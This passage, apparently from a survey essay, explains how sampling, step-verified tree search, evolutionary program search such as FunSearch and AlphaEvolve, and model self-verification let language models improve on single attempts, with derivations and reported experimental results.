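The formula follows from giving each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that it beats. A single sample is equally likely to land at any rank, so its rank has density 1, while the rank of the best of n samples has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log of the ratio of the second density to the first is log n + (n − 1)·log u. Log u averages −1/n over the best samples, so the log ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 3.6 for 100 samples, 8.2 for 10,000 and 12.8 for a million.

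The derivation treats the ranks as continuous, which assumes that the model never produces the same output twice and that no two outputs tie. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show that without this condition the formula is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the chance of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. If every output gets a different score, the formula is nearly exact as long as n²δ is small, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. This usually holds for long texts, since any exact wording of a page is extremely unlikely, but it fails for one-word answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language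 Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of divergence.

On right-or-wrong tasks, all correct answers tie for the top score, so with enough samples, best-of-n picks one of them at random. The divergence then levels off at log(1/p), where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. If p is 1 in 1,000, the divergence is about 6.9 with either ten thousand samples or ten billion.

With or without ties, best-of-n makes any particular output at most n times more likely than a single draw does, because it can only return an output that was drawn. A million samples can make a one-in-a-million output likely, but an output with a chance of 10⁻³⁰ still has a chance of at most 10⁻²⁴.

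### The human frontier as a record

The human frontier is itself the best of many attempts. Since at least the 1990s, economists have modelled each new idea as a draw from a probability distribution, with progress coming from the best draw so far. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) builds on this research.

Suppose people have made n_h attempts at a task and a model makes n_a attempts, all independent draws from one distribution, with no ties. Each attempt is then equally likely to be the best of them all, so the chance that the model holds the record is

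n_a / (n_a + n_h)

The formula does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so heavy tails are not a problem. Against 10,000 human attempts, 10,000 model attempts have an even chance of holding the record, and a million have a 99 percent chance, even though the model's average attempt is exactly as good as a person's. With a single human attempt, the formula becomes n/(n + 1), which Beirami and colleagues give as the upper limit on how often the best of n samples beats one fresh sample.

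New records become rare as attempts accumulate. Sabhapandit shows that the expected number of records in N independent attempts is about ln N + 0.58, or about ten in the first 10,000 attempts and only four or five more in the next 990,000. A new record may beat the old one only slightly, and the size of the margin depends on the tail of the distribution.

A model whose average attempt is worse than people's can still hold the record, but it pays heavily. Suppose quality is normal with the same spread for both. The best of 10,000 human attempts is then about 3.9 standard deviations above the human average. If the model's average is one standard deviation lower, its best attempt has to be 4.9 standard deviations above its own average, which takes about a million samples. The cost changes quickly with the size of the handicap:

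| Model's average compared with people's | Samples to match the best of 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation higher | Fewer than 300 |
| The same | 10,000 |
| One standard deviation lower | About a million |
| Two standard deviations lower | More than 200 million |

A narrow range of outputs raises the number of samples needed about as much as a low average does. If the model matches the human average but its outputs vary only 80 percent as much as human outputs, it needs roughly 800,000 samples. This is a reason to worry about any training that makes a model more consistent. The table also shows that a modest improvement in the model, of one standard deviation, can save more money than any discount on sampling.

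Human attempts differ from independent draws, mostly in ways that favour people. Mathematicians read one another's failed proofs and start where the last person got stuck, so ten thousand attempts by a community can achieve much more than ten thousand isolated ones. The people who set records are also rarely typical of those who try. By contrast, a model's samples all come from the same parameters and may share a blind spot, in which case the millionth sample adds much less than the formula implies.

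But n_h is small for most questions. Famous problems have had thousands of attempts, while a minor open question in a specialist journal may have had three. If the model's attempts are as good as those three, it needs 27 of them for a 90 percent chance of holding the record. Models should therefore set many records on neglected problems before they set any on famous ones, and a record on a neglected problem is weak evidence that a model is better than people at the task.

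### Ideas that no human would write

The imitation puzzle is that a human-like prior may give a truly new idea a negligible probability, and best-of-n can multiply that probability by at most n.

Whether repeated sampling can produce a discovery depends heavily on how likely the model is to make each unusual choice the discovery requires. Suppose it takes ten such choices in a row, and the model gets each one right one time in a hundred. The chance of getting all ten right is 10⁻²⁰, which is out of reach at any price. If the model gets each one right one time in five, the chance is about one in ten million, and at a cent per attempt a success costs about $100,000 on average. Checking partial work can lower the cost much further. The argument from negligible probability is therefore correct for some priors and wrong for others, and describing a prior as human-like doesn't establish which kind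 it is.

The relevant p is the combined probability of every output that would pass the check. Any exact page of text has a tiny probability, even a page of clichés, but a proof can be worded in a huge number of ways.

The objection looked strong in early 2025. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) discusses Patel's question to an AI scientist about why language models, which have memorised an enormous amount of human knowledge, hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel suggested that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much medicine would notice that two facts about symptoms together imply a cure.

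In May 2026 an OpenAI model made a connection of this kind in geometry. The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had conjectured that this number grows only very slightly faster than n, and the model disproved this with tools from algebraic number theory. According to OpenAI, number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they had anything to do with distances in the plane.

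This supports the main reply to the objection, which is that one model combines knowledge no single person holds. Suppose an idea requires two specialised tools, and one mathematician in a thousand knows each. If knowing one is unrelated to knowing the other, one mathematician in a million knows both, and there may be no such person alive. The idea is then nearly impossible for any individual to write, but a model that has learned both tools only has to combine them.

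An article from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) is more reserved about what the model added. It notes that the model worked with ideas and strategies mathematicians had already explored. It considers the crucial ingredients to be the assumption that Erdős was wrong and the willingness to put a lot of effort into known approaches until one gave a counterexample. This fits the argument from sampling fairly well. Most people who work on a conjecture by Erdős probably expect it to be true, so few of them spend months trying to disprove it, while a model can make many attempts based on an unpopular assumption.

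However, a perfect imitator would combine the two tools only as rarely as people do. It would write like a number theorist in some samples and like a geometer in others, in the same proportions as its training data. The reply therefore works only if the model does something sensible where it has no human text to imitate. Abreu and colleagues built a small version of this situation in their artificial world. They asked questions that require chaining two facts, and chose them so that no simulated expert knew both. They argue that a model can answer such questions if learning a general rule for chaining facts is simpler than memorising every pair, because training then favours the rule. This is plausible for real models too, but chaining two stated facts is far easier than seeing that an abstract theory bears on a geometry problem.

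Developers also train the models of 2026 on answers that pass checks, so these models are not pure imitators either. The unit distance result is therefore good evidence about what current systems can reach, but weaker evidence about what a model trained only by imitation can reach. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds abilities that the original model lacked or only makes rare successes more common. One way to study this question is to measure coverage. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses success within a few samples to measure how readily a model solves a problem, and success within many samples to measure what it can solve at all. In that study of on-policy distillation, a related training method, gains seen with few samples can persist or reverse as the number of samples grows.

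The number of combinations a generator can draw from grows exponentially with the number of ideas. Twenty ideas have about a million subsets, and three hundred have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones shows that if the number of draws grows this fast, even distributions without heavy tails can produce steady exponential growth. But someone has to try the combinations, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. A human-like prior helps by concentrating attempts on combinations that a knowledgeable person would find promising, though it also steers attempts away from combinations that look absurd but work.

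Some discoveries may need more than combination. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but lack a mechanism for inventing new explanatory hypotheses. His case study is general relativity, which Einstein developed with very little observational data. Einstein's work was still partly combination, since the curved geometry he needed already existed and he learned it from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. The idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time is harder to explain as combination. No one has a good estimate of p for such an idea, and testing a new physical theory can take years, so a generator could not learn much from a million wrong guesses.

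## Search that checks partial work

Best-of-n checks an attempt only after the model has finished it. On long problems this wastes most of the work, because an early mistake ruins the later steps that depend on it. A step verifier checks partial work, so a system can discard a bad step as soon as it appears.

### Ten billion attempts or a hundred steps

Suppose a solution needs L steps, and the model gets each one right with probability q. A complete attempt is right with probability qᴸ, so sampling whole solutions takes about q⁻ᴸ attempts. With a step verifier that is sound and never rejects a right step, the model can sample first steps until one passes, keep it, and go on to the second. Each step takes 1/q samples on average, so the whole solution takes L/q. With q = 0.1 and L = 10, the costs are:

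- whole solutions: 0.1⁻¹⁰ = 10 billion attempts
- one step at a time: 10/0.1 = 100 step samples

Checking partial work lets a model with a human-like prior find solutions that are out of reach for best-of-n. If a verifier can confirm each choice as the model makes it, getting ten one-in-a-hundred choices right in a row takes only about a thousand samples.

The calculation assumes that the verifier can judge a step without seeing the rest of the solution, and that a correct step never leads to a dead end. Both assumptions often fail. A digit in a Sudoku can follow the rules when it is placed and still make the grid impossible to finish, and a valid deduction may not help prove the theorem.

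Dead ends increase the number of samples needed, though not necessarily back to ten billion. Suppose half of the steps that pass are dead ends, and they can only be detected after the tenth step. One chain in 1,024 avoids them all, and each chain takes 100 samples, so a solution takes about 100,000. If the verifier could detect dead ends immediately, a solution would take 200.

A better score for a partial solution is therefore the chance that the model, continuing from that point, will reach an answer that passes. A dead end scores zero even if every step in it is correct. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that exact scores can save an exponential amount of work. In one example, a model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and an answer is correct if it contains no c. If answers are 100 letters long, only about one in 4 × 10¹⁷ is correct,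 but replacing each c as it appears produces a correct answer after writing about 150 letters in total. Exact scores are usually intractable to compute, so practical systems use estimates.

### Searching a tree of steps

The possible solutions to a problem form a tree. The root is the problem statement, each branch adds a step, and each leaf is a finished solution. A tree search repeatedly picks a partial solution, has the model write several possible next steps, and scores the results to decide where to continue.

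*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) describes a simple version called beam search, in which a step is typically a paragraph of reasoning. Suppose the system keeps four partial solutions. The model writes four possible next steps for each, the verifier scores all sixteen results, and the system keeps the top four. This repeats until the solutions are complete. The method is called greedy search if the system keeps only one partial solution, and best-of-n if it keeps all sixteen and writes one next step for each.

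Beam search never goes back to a branch it has discarded. Other methods do:

- **Depth-first search** follows one branch until it fails, then returns to the latest step that has an untried alternative.
- **Best-first search** keeps a list of every unexpanded branch and always continues the one with the highest score, so it backtracks whenever the current branch starts to look worse than an older one.
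- **Monte Carlo tree search** uses what it finds deeper in the tree to update the scores of earlier steps, and gives some priority to branches it has rarely tried.

The same methods work for formal proofs in a language such as Lean. Each point in the tree is then a list of statements that still need proof, and a step either proves one of them or replaces it with simpler ones. The proof checker rejects every invalid step, but it doesn't show which valid steps bring the proof closer to completion, so the search has to estimate this.

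### Why learned step scores mislead

The estimate usually comes from a process reward model, a model trained to score partial reasoning. In one training method, the generator finishes each partial solution several times, and the share of completions with correct final answers becomes the target score.

Searching with such models gave disappointing results in 2025. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested several tree searches on 23 mathematical reasoning problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. None beat best-of-n, even though they used more compute. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), choosing the best of eight candidates at every step did only slightly better than choosing the best of eight complete solutions. The generators were small and newer ones are far stronger, but the underlying problem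 doesn't depend on the generator's size.

A search selects steps with high scores, and some high scores are mistakes. Suppose the model proposes sixteen next steps, only one of which can still lead to the right answer. That step's true score is one point higher than the others', and the verifier's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The largest error among the fifteen dead ends averages about 1.7 points, so a dead end gets the top score about three times in four. Joo and Klabjan prove a more general result, in which the risk depends on how noisy the verifier is, how many candidates can still succeed, and how far apart the true scores are.

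Mistakes then accumulate over the length of the solution. If a greedy search picks a good step 95 percent of the time, it has only a 36 percent chance of still being on a good branch after twenty steps. Joo and Klabjan assume that scores get more accurate towards the end of a solution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search* found that scores get less reliable with depth, so the problem may be worse than the theory implies.

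A wider beam helps because the search loses every good branch only if several errors coincide. Joo and Klabjan go further by keeping partial solutions that score well and differ from one another, so one kind of error is less likely to fill the whole beam. Their method improved on ordinary step-guided search by 17 to 35 percent on average without retraining.

### Backtracking when the verifier errs

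Backtracking can also make up for a bad verifier. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a verifier whose scores lag one step behind. It gives every candidate for the next step the same score, so a search that only moves forward does no better than choosing at random. But one step later the score shows whether the previous choice was good, and a search that can backtrack can then undo a bad one.

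Their algorithm, VGB, takes a random walk on the tree. Each move either adds a step or erases the last one. The chance of adding a particular step is proportional to the model's probability of writing it times the verifier's score for the result. The chance of erasing is proportional to the score of the current partial solution.

A high score makes erasing more likely, but the probability depends on how that score compares with the scores of the continuations. If the verifier gave the current partial solution 0.8, its continuations should also average 0.8, weighted by how likely the model is to write them. If they average only 0.2, the earlier score was probably too high. When the walk moves, it then goes back four times in five, compared with half the time if the continuations average 0.8.

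Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the time VGB needs grows roughly with the cube of the solution's length, provided that the step scores are never wrong by more than a fixed factor and the check on finished answers is exact. Sampling whole solutions can take exponentially long. VGB also returns correct answers in nearly the same proportions as whole-solution sampling, so it doesn't concentrate on whichever one the verifier scores highest.

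The fixed-factor condition is demanding, because a verifier violates it by giving even one promising branch a score of zero, however accurate its other scores are. The experiments were modest, with tasks such as completing strings of brackets and writing a test for a simple Python function. VGB generally gave a better mix of accuracy and variety than simpler methods, but it usually needed more computation.

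### Evolving whole programs

Many optimisation problems don't divide neatly into steps, but they do have a score that can rise gradually. Evolutionary program search uses a complete but mediocre program as its partial work, and each improvement to the program is a step. The algorithm is a loop:

1. Keep a pool of programs, each with its score.
2. Pick a few programs from the pool, favouring high scores, and show them to the model.
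3. Ask the model for a new variant.
4. Run the variant and score it.
5. Add it to the pool if it works, and repeat.

If setting a record takes ten improvements and each one raises the score, the search can keep each improvement as it finds it. But if the score doesn't change until all ten are in place, the search has to sample whole solutions until one contains all ten.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, was the first of these to set records on well-known open problems in mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to cap sets in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). A cap set is a set of points, no three in a line, in a grid with three positions along each of n dimensions. Lines can wrap around the edges of the grid, and the problem is to find the largest cap set.

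FunSearch started from a short program that adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. Each prompt showed two earlier versions of that function, the worse one first, and the model continued the series with a third. FunSearch kept the programs on separate "islands" that evolved independently. Every four hours it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each from a top program on a surviving island.

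In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, and the results took on the order of a million samples. A related search raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in it, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, although the best upper bound was still 2.756.

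FunSearch looks for a program that generates the answer rather than the answer itself. One of its record constructions contains more than 200,000 vectors, but the program that generates them is a few lines long. People tend to write short, regular code, and a model trained on their code does too. In this case a human-like prior helps, because many of the best mathematical objects are also regular.

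### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. It uses much stronger models than FunSearch did and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, and it works with evaluations that take hours. It can also run the tests that need the least computation first, then run the others only on programs that pass.

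Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Many of the matched constructions were probably already optimal. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as a bound that fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

The best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Other methods already used fewer, but they don't work when the entries are themselves matrices, so they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues also report improvements for 13 other matrix sizes.

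For most of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a construction. Each program got a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to the model could produce a program that quickly searched millions of candidates. Early in a run, the best programs made large, rough improvements, and later ones specialised in small refinements.

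Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, extended the tests to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several. They conclude that it excels at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress requires a deep new insight.

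In one experiment, a hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's search for small Nikodym sets, a kind of point set in finite geometry. At first it fell well short of the best known construction, but after being told only that a construction of that size was possible, it found several. Nobody can honestly give that hint when the goal is to beat the best human result, though a researcher could try guessing.

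The amount of human work varies a lot. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. This is probably because many mathematical problems already come with a precise measure of success, while a scientist may have to work one out.

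Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system had improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling salesman problem and had helped mathematicians solve problems posed by Erdős. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system developed outside Google, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that broke ten circle-packing records for only $28, using one model call per round and no pool of programs.

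A more recent method lets the model experiment before it submits a program for scoring. In Peng, Lan and colleagues' *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent stays on each island and runs its own tests on the current program between official evaluations. It reached the comparison systems' final quality with far fewer evaluations and at a similar cost. An otherwise identical version without the experiments did worse. The method is especially useful when the official evaluation is slow or expensive.

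### Proposing, testing and revising within one answer

A reasoning model can do some of this search without a separate program. It writes a long chain of text before its final answer, and each new token depends on everything it has written so far. It can propose a solution, test it, find an error, and return to an earlier point by writing that it will try something else. The branches of the search tree then appear one after another in a single text.

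Suppose the task is to find a positive whole number n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime. The model might try 1, 2 and 3, get 43, 47 and 53, and notice that all three are prime. It could then try 4, or it could ask what would give the result a factor other than 1 and itself. If n is 41, every term is divisible by 41, so the sum is too. Here the model uses its failed attempts to find a better approach, which it couldn't do if each attempt were sampled independently.

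The model decides when to check its work, when to give up on a branch, and where to return to. This makes the search flexible, but a wrong judgement can end a good line of work or prolong a bad one. Failed attempts also stay in the text, where they use up space and can make the model repeat the same idea. A model that can run code while it reasons has a more reliable check, at least for the parts of the problem that code can test.

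The closest controlled evidence comes from experiments in which a model revises a program over several calls. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for doing this on 40 programming contest problems, with 600,000 tokens (about four dollars) per problem for each method. In independent refinement, each attempt starts from the problem statement and lasts six turns. At each turn after the first, the model sees its best program so far and the test results, plus its latest program if that one was worse. ShinkaEvolve is an open system that keeps a pool of programs. FlashEvolve, which Xu and colleagues designed, is a refinement method that usually builds on the best program and restarts when progress stalls.

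| Method | Programs tested per problem | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, as adapted by Xu and colleagues | 27 | 1402 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |

Best-of-n tested the most programs but didn't use the results to improve later ones. ShinkaEvolve could test only 27, partly because programs from its pool took up almost half of each prompt. It also gained less from each program it tested, and even with twice the tokens, it scored 108 points below FlashEvolve. Detailed feedback helped the model repair programs. When Xu and colleagues removed error messages and individual test results, the share of partly failing programs that the model fully repaired in its next turn fell from 52 to 36 percent.

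This is good evidence that revising an earlier attempt works better than guessing afresh, but it doesn't settle whether keeping a pool of candidates is worthwhile in a long search. FunSearch drew about a million samples, and a pool may help only after the easy improvements have run out. A program can also do well in the contests without being the best, while a record attempt has to beat all previous attempts.

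### Plateaus and lost variety

Evolutionary searches often stall. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four systems. Scores typically jumped and then stayed flat. The final program was usually only four to six edits from the starting one, so most of the search went to branches that contributed nothing to it.

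The searches also repeated earlier work. In the median run, about 30 percent of the lines of code the model added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose during nearly every run. Showing the model what it has already deleted might help, as Pelleriti and colleagues suggest.

Many of the late gains came from adjusting constants in the programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their constants with a standard optimiser, using only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result was at least as good as the best program of the whole run. A higher score is therefore weak evidence of a new idea, though a record set by tuning, such as a tighter packing, is still valid.

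A search can also raise its score without finding a better solution. On the contest problems, two of the four systems often produced programs that did better on the public tests but worse on the hidden ones. In one case, an improvement on the public tests came with a loss of 1,610 rating points. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in using AlphaEvolve to look for algorithms that play many games. Evolving the general and game-specific parts together produced changes that fitted the quirks of individual games, so the two parts had to be evolved separately.

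Even an exact score can give a search too little direction. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for a way to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The number of touching pairs would be a correct score, but it wouldn't improve when two cylinders moved closer without touching. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster. FunSearch also needed a graded score, so Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside its scope.

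A search that always builds on the best program so far can get stuck, because the pool fills with variations on one early success. Islands help protect against this, as does mixing models. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only a top model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model's ideas were worse on average but more varied. In short searches, starting over may be enough. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, attempts that began from the problem statement did about as well as those that began from the best program so far.

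## Models that check their own answers

Many tasks have no proof checker, test suite or exact score, so the only practical verifier may be a language model, perhaps the same one that wrote the answers. Using a model this way can still improve the answers, as long as it can tell its better answers from its worse ones. The GV-gap measures how well it does so.

### The gap in numbers

The verifier g gives every answer y to a question x a weight, w(x, y). If the verifier only passes or fails answers, the weight is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A verifier that scores answers from 1 to 10 can do the same with a cut-off. Reweighting multiplies the generator's probability of writing each answer by that answer's weight, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

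f_g(y|x) = f(y|x) · w(x, y) / Σ f(y′|x) · w(x, y′)

The sum runs over all possible answers y′. The GV-gap is then J(f_g) − J(f), the rise in average quality.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right four times. It then checks all ten answers and passes three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 40 percent across all ten answers and 60 percent among the five that passed, so the gap is 20 points. If the model had passed two right answers and three wrong ones, accuracy among those five would also be 40 percent, and the gap would be zero.

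For a single question, the gap equals the covariance between weight and quality, divided by the average weight. In the example, the average weight is 0.5, the average quality is 0.4, and the average of their product is 0.3. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the gap is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, or 20 points. A verifier therefore helps whenever it tends to give better answers more weight, even if it passes most answers. But if all ten answers are wrong, quality doesn't vary and no verifier can produce a gap.

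A generator that is 99 percent accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and averages the results across questions. In the example, the gain is 20 points and the room for improvement is 60, so the relative gap is one third.

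### What the models of 2024 gained

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. They sampled 128 answers to each question and had the model judge each answer once. One method scored an answer by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote a short justification and then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. They also ran knockout tournaments, in which the model compared two answers at a time.

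The table shows the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the easier set of maths word problems, with written scores and a cut-off of 8:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The gap hardly changes above 4 billion parameters, but the relative gap mostly rises because larger models have less room to improve. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's original training on text. Models already trained as assistants did not always follow this trend.

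The smallest models gained almost nothing by most methods, although the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained 3 to 5 points when it kept the answers it rated most likely to be "Correct". The results of that method were erratic. Keeping the top fifth of answers raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 by 7.4 points but lowered that of the 14-billion-parameter version by 5.6, so the larger model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Having the models write out a score gave steadier results, but the scores were generous, and 10 out of 10 was the most common score for every model whose scores were plotted.

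The gap never reached one point on trivia questions. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 answered 41 percent of them correctly and gained 0.3 points from checking its answers. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little because a model either has learned a fact or hasn't.

Results were most uneven on Sudoku. Besides the large Qwen models, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved much, from 1.7 percent of grids correct to about 7 percent. Llama 3 at the same size did slightly worse than before.

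### Why an easy check can be hard for a model

A language model checks a Sudoku grid by writing the check out as text, and it can make a mistake at any point. The models received each puzzle as a string of 16 digits, in which the digits of a row are next to each other but those of a column are four places apart. If a model judges each of the twelve rows, columns and blocks correctly 95 percent of the time, it will get all twelve right only 54 percent of the time, and so will reject nearly half of all correct grids.

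Even that verifier would be very useful, because it would pass a wrong grid less than 3 percent of the time. The smaller models did far worse. Their gap was near zero, which means they passed right and wrong grids at about the same rate, so they weren't effectively checking the grids, whatever they wrote.

Song and colleagues think the models' training text probably contained many checks of mathematical work but few of Sudoku grids. This is a guess made after the fact, but it would explain why the same models improved on word problems, where checking is not obviously easier than solving.

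### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

People can often pick a name from a list when they can't remember it unaided. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, looked for the same difference in language models. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, with each fact worded ten different ways. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. This gap exists only within a certain range of exposure, because models could do neither with too little training and most could do both with enough.

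The order was similar in commercial models. GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score for half of the basketball games tested from around 2013. When shown a proposed score, it accepted the correct one 80 percent of the time and rejected a slightly altered one 88 percent of the time. On a wider set of basketball scores, share-index prices and lottery numbers, it answered 45 percent of the questions correctly and judged 73 percent of proposed answers correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65 and 83 percent on the same two tasks.

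These pairs of numbers overstate the difference, because random guessing would judge half of the proposals correctly but almost never produce a correct basketball score. Davidson and colleagues correct for this in their definitions by subtracting the 50 percent expected from guessing.

They explain the missing gap on trivia by supposing that the models had seen those facts often enough for both abilities to level off. This doesn't fit well with a model that got 59 percent of the questions wrong, unless it had seen almost every fact either many times or hardly at all. The source of the wrong answers may matter more. Davidson and colleagues made them by altering correct answers at random, whereas Song and colleagues had each model reject its own wrong answers. A model produces those because it assigns them a high probability, so they should be much harder for it to reject. Davidson and colleagues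 did not test best-of-n, and their results don't show that a model could recognize which of its own guesses are correct.

When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one too. More reasoning effort didn't help recognition much. It raised the share of correct answers that GPT 5.4 accepted from 82 to 90 percent, but lowered the share of wrong answers it rejected from 64 to 61 percent.

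### Checking another model's answers

The generator and the verifier can also be different models. Song and colleagues tried many pairings within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. When they varied one model and kept the other fixed, the gap rose with the verifier's size and fell with the generator's. It fell because a stronger generator makes errors that are harder to spot. A small model checking a larger one sometimes produced no gap.

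*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with newer models on 12 sets of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As generators got stronger, verifiers caught far fewer of their errors. A good verifier therefore helps weak generators most. Filtering answers with GPT-4o closed about three quarters of the performance difference between a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter one. With strong generators, GPT-4o sometimes helped no more than a 7-billion-parameter verifier, and neither helped much.

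Problem difficulty mainly affected how verifiers judged correct answers, with more of these rejected on hard problems. This is in part because a verifier often tries to solve the problem itself, makes a mistake, and then marks the correct answer wrong. Such rejections hinder attempts to surpass the best human performance, where correct answers are already rare. If the verifier rejects nine correct answers in ten, the generator has to produce ten times as many, and if the verifier always makes the same mistake, no number of samples will be enough.

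How much a verifier helps depends on its relation to the model it checks, as well as on its size. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from being checked by another model in the same family, and most from being checked by a model from a different family. Strong models were especially likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, presumably because they were prone to the same mistakes.

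The strongest models in that study gained almost nothing from checking themselves, which seems to contradict the finding that the relative gap grows with compute. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models already check their work while they write. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but only 1 to 2 percent of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. A small gap can therefore mean that a model has already used its ability to check, although the phrases don't prove that the checking was effective.

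Using a different model as the judge can raise or lower accuracy. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) studies close votes among one model's answers to maths problems. On 59 such votes, adding another answer from the same model left accuracy unchanged on average, while adding a verdict from a second model raised it by 24.2 points. When the two models swapped roles, the outside verdict lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an outside verifier should be both different from the generator and better than it on the disputed questions.

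### When models produce better than they judge

A model can be a competent generator and a poor judge, as *The Generative AI Paradox* proposed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether learning to solve maths problems also teaches a model to judge solutions. They trained some copies of three small Qwen2.5 models to solve problems and others only to say whether their own solutions were right. Then they had all of them judge solutions by another model:

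| Model | Judgements correct before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to solve problems left the smallest one worse than chance at judging answers and made the middle one a poorer judge. But it improved the largest model's judgement nearly as much as training it directly to judge did, so solving and judging may not be separate skills in bigger models.

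More surprisingly, models trained only to judge solutions did about as well at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge averaged 38.4 percent on six sets of maths problems, against 38.9 percent for the one trained to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute the reduction to fewer needless rechecks. Both kinds of training took their labels from an answer key, so neither could use problems that nobody has solved.

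There is also evidence that models judge answers better than they produce them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three leading models on difficult, open-ended maths problems and found that they consistently judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had got right. But this is a low bar, because a model that marked every step as correct would have the same share on both measures.

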